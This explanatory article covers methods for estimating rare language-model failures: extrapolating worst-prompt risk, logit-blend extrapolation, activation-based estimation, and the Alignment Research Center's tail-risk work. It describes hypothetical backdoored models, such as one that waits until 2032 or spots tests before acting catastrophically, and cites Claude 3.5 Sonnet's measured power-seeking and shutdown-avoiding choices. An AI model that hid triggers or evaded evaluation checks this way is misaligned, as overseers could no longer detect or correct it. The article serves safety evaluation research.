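| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
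| Share of prompts above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 prompts) | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, even though 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Some of those misses would not matter in practice, since a forecast of one in a billion leads to the same decision as a true value of one in a trillion. The average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

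Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher success rate of 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Each piece of information had only 100,000 prompts, which allowed only one such test per piece and model.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what an evaluator would want to know, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. They used results from at most 1,000 prompts to forecast results for at most 10,000. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when assuming that the worst prompt in the evaluation set would remain the worst. In cases where no evaluation prompt succeeded more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast correctly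 predicted this 75% of the time. An evaluator would also need to know how often it predicted this wrongly.

They also tried the method on misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under about 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The forecasts for the worst system prompt had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. But when no system prompt in the evaluation set made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the errors rose to 14 and 18 points. The advantage was therefore smaller where a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

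### When the highest scores mislead

The forecast depends on very few prompts. In the worked example, if the 1-in-1,000 prompt had a probability of 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would rise from 1.7% to 6.1%. If it had a probability of 3 in 100,000, the forecast would fall to 0.3%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it, because the ten highest scores in a set of 1,000 depend partly on which prompts happened to be sampled. The worst prompt in such a set could easily be one that users would send once in 300 prompts or once in 40,000.

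Schwarzer and Niekum show that this luck also tends to push the forecasts up, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The usual procedure treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event. On average, on a logarithmic scale, that score is about 1.8 times rarer than assumed, while the tenth-highest is only about 5% rarer. The line therefore climbs too fast as prompts get rarer. A different rule for assigning probabilities to the scores removes this bias, but some random error remains even if the true tail is perfectly straight.

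The tail may not be straight. Jones and colleagues justify the line with extreme value theory, which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. Their method assumes the Gumbel family, which they chose partly by analogy with the smooth trends that appear when developers train models for longer. Even within that family, convergence can be slow, and Schwarzer and Niekum note that some tails, including those of bell curves, are not straight on this scale. If high scores become rare faster than the line implies, the forecast is too high; if they become rare more slowly, it is too low and gives the evaluator false reassurance.

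The worst errors come from kinds of prompt that are missing from the evaluation set. Suppose that, in the worked example, 1 user prompt in 20,000 is of a kind that produces the behaviour half the time. A random set of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect them. But a deployment of 100,000 prompts would almost certainly include at least one, so the worst prompt would produce the behaviour about 50% of the time instead of the forecast 1.7%.

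Something similar seems to happen with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to prompts from the WildChat collection marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast for the small model Qwen3-0.6B was about 60 times too low, although it extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050 others. Jones and colleagues had one model write their prompts from standard instructions, so those prompts may have been more alike than real users' prompts.

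Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method, by fine-tuning it so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. Each prompt's score influences the training only when the resulting change would lower that score, which makes the model less likely to become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version for Qwen3-0.6B cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3, which reduces the error itself by a factor of about 1.8. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method, and a kind of prompt absent from the training could still produce scores that depart from the line.

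Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same population, and they did not test what happens when attackers adapt. Their longest forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation set. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line a million-fold, and no experiment has yet tested whether it holds that far.

### Extending a trend between two models

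An evaluator who wants to know how often one particular request gets a harmful answer can't find out from a set of prompts. In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed logit path extrapolation, which uses a less safe variant of the same model and measures how the failure rate changes along a series of blends between the two. Importance sampling also uses such a variant, but weights its outputs one by one.

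A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it converts to a probability. For each token of the answer, the blend uses

blended logit = α × (original model's logit) + (1 − α) × (variant's logit).

The blend ranges from the less safe variant at α = 0 to the original model at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly linearly as α rose, once the rate was below about 50%. They therefore start with blends that fail often, measure the failure rate as they raise α in steps of 0.05 until a blend produces no failures, then fit a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extend it to α = 1.

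Suppose the blends at α = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give harmful answers 27%, 9%, 3% and 1% of the time. The rate falls by a factor of three at each step, so after four more steps, at the original model (α = 1), it would be about 0.012%, or 1 in 8,100. This estimate takes 400 answers, 100 from each blend, whereas the original model would probably give no harmful answers in 400 attempts.

The estimate is imprecise, though. The 1% at α = 0.6 is a single harmful answer in 100. If there had been two, the fitted line would be flatter and the final estimate 3.7 times as high. Stopping at the first blend with no failures may also bias the result upwards. A blend with a true rate of 0.33% has a 28% chance of producing at least one failure in 100 answers, and when it does, the fit uses a measured rate of at least 1%.

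Pernice and Aranguri tested logit path extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. For the requests that never got a harmful answer in 100 attempts, they compared how well different methods could separate those that would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from those that would get none. Logit path extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and did better than importance sampling.

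The score in this test was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request from the riskier group gets a higher estimate than one from the safer group. It depends only on how the requests are ranked, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The saving of up to 30 times therefore applies to finding the requests that need attention, and the test does not establish how accurate the estimated rates are. For individual requests, Pernice and Aranguri also plot the extended line alongside the rate from 100,000 answers, but this is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

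They acknowledge that the straight line is only an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere. The evaluator can check it across the blends she measures, but not over the last stretch before α = 1, where failures are too rare to observe. In the example above, if the rate fell tenfold rather than threefold at each of the last four steps, the true rate would be 1 in a million, about 120 times lower than the estimate. Underestimating the rate would be more dangerous. Importance sampling has its own weaknesses, but it does not assume any particular trend.

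The method could extend to any pass-or-fail test, such as whether an automated attacker succeeds at any point in a long conversation. It could also supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues need to fit their line. An evaluator who combined the two would be extrapolating twice, and errors in the estimates for individual prompts would affect the forecast across prompts.

### Estimating from internal activations

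Both methods described so far need failing outputs, or at least a measurable chance of failure. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for a method that needs neither. They created the benchmark of tiny models mentioned in the previous section, where the rare event is that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, which is usually too few to see the event even once.

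Their main proposal, quadratic logit decomposition, works in four steps:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record its activations just before the final step, which turns them into logits.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, including parts from different inputs. From 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations.
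4. Calculate the share of combinations that would make the chosen token the top choice. Sorting the parts makes it unnecessary to check every combination.

Suppose the event occurs only when both parts have extreme values, and each part is extreme for 1 input in 10,000. About seven of the 65,536 inputs would be extreme in one part and about seven in the other, but probably none in both. Recombining the parts still gives an estimate of 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

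Multiplying the probabilities of an extreme value in each of two parts gives the right failure rate only if the parts are independent. Two quantities can be uncorrelated overall and still tend to be extreme together. If each part has an extreme value 1 time in 10,000, multiplying gives an estimate of 1 in 100 million. But if an extreme value in one part came with an extreme value in the other 10% of the time, the true rate would be 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the estimate.

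Wu and Hilton compared quadratic logit decomposition with two forms of importance sampling, which search for inputs likely to produce the chosen token. On average over eight types of input, both forms did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which in turn did better than fitting a bell curve to the token's margin. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The form of importance sampling that changes each input step by step did better than the other on the larger models, probably because the effects of individual tokens depend more on each other in those models.

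The scores somewhat overstate how well all the methods would work in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator estimating the probability of a real rare failure would have no true probabilities to fit the formula to. The benchmark also differs greatly from practical safety testing, since its inputs were mostly random strings of tokens and its outputs were single tokens, whereas the failures that matter usually involve long answers or actions.

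### A trigger that no test contains

Wu and Hilton work on this problem at the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment. They remain interested in activations even though importance sampling performed better, because it has to find inputs that cause the failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that privately checks, on every input, whether the year is 2032 yet. The model behaves perfectly until it finds that it is, and then does something catastrophic. A tester could change the dates on some news articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit and conclude that it is being tested.

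In an extreme case from cryptography, Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody could find an input that gives a particular code. But anyone who knows what the model computes can treat the codes as random and immediately calculate the probability of that particular code.

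A similar approach might work for a hidden trigger. Hilton suggests that testers who can't write a fully convincing article from 2032 could randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name. Suppose the model checks three details, and each check passes in 1 of every 1,000 such articles. In 100,000 test articles, each check would pass about 100 times, but all three would almost certainly never pass together. If an algorithm could find the three checks inside the model and determine that passing all three leads to catastrophe, it could estimate a probability of 1 in a billion without the failure ever occurring in testing.

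The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that even a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophic failure could distinguish a well-intentioned model from one that is only pretending to be safe. The well-intentioned model would almost never carry out a complex catastrophic plan by accident, while the other would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to carry one out. Developers could also train a model to reduce the estimated probability, which might remove triggers for failure that ordinary training against known failures would miss.

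### Whether such estimates are feasible

Critics doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities for a realistic model. A chatbot given a few random words could write countless different long answers that end with a threat, and an algorithm would have to account for all of them. If the chatbot can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there, which analyzing the model can't reveal.

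The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurate estimation is computationally infeasible in general, but argues that a reasonable guess is often possible. Its example is a logical formula made of many conditions, each of which a random input satisfies with probability 7/8. Deciding whether any input satisfies all the conditions can be infeasible, but for a randomly chosen formula with 100 conditions, (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million, is a sensible estimate of the share of inputs that satisfy them all.

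A trained model is not random, however, and neither is a trigger that it acquired in training. The Center argues that training had to find whatever makes the model dangerous, so a parallel process with similar resources should be able to find it too. The estimate would then account for everything the model "knows" about when it will misbehave. Critics reply that nobody has clearly explained what "knows" means here. If it refers to the model's own expectation of seeing its trigger, extracting that expectation is a separate unsolved problem, which the Center had been studying for years as "eliciting latent knowledge".

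Another objection is that testers may be unable to describe a suitable range of inputs. They would need a way to generate realistic cases in which the model might misbehave, without knowing any case in which it does. The probabilities also depend on how often details occur together in the real world. If the three details in Hilton's example always occurred together in genuine articles, the chance of a genuine article matching all three would be 1 in 1,000, a million times the estimate that assumes independence. This correlation is a fact about the world, and testers may not be able to find it anywhere in the model.

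Hilton answers that testers already have to imagine plausible situations when they search for failures by hand, and that a range of situations is easier to specify than one example that causes a failure. Randomising details makes the testers' task easier, but only for details they can generate. The Alignment Research Center concedes that a model could wait to misbehave until it sees something they can't generate, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day. Random guesses would contain the solution so rarely that even a perfect estimate of the failure rate over those guesses would be practically zero.

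The estimate also requires an automatic check for catastrophic actions. If the check catches only a small share of them, the estimate will be too low but may still reveal a dangerous model. If the check can never recognise some catastrophic actions, a model that can predict which ones could take them and still appear safe. False alarms make the estimate too high. If the check wrongly flagged one action in ten million, a dangerous model that took a catastrophic action on one in a billion test inputs would look no different from a safe one.

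Progress so far has been on much simpler problems. In 2024, the Center reported that its methods had not beaten importance sampling. By October 2025, Hilton and his colleagues had gone back to small networks with random weights and found an algorithm that beat random sampling for a network with a single layer. Trained models are much harder, because an algorithm has to find and use all the structure that training created. The researchers conjecture that analysing how a system works can always give estimates at least as good as those from random sampling. But they allow the algorithm a hint about structure it might otherwise miss, because detecting a deliberately hidden trigger may be infeasible without a hint. For a model with a trigger like the one in the 2032 example, someone would still have to supply that hint.
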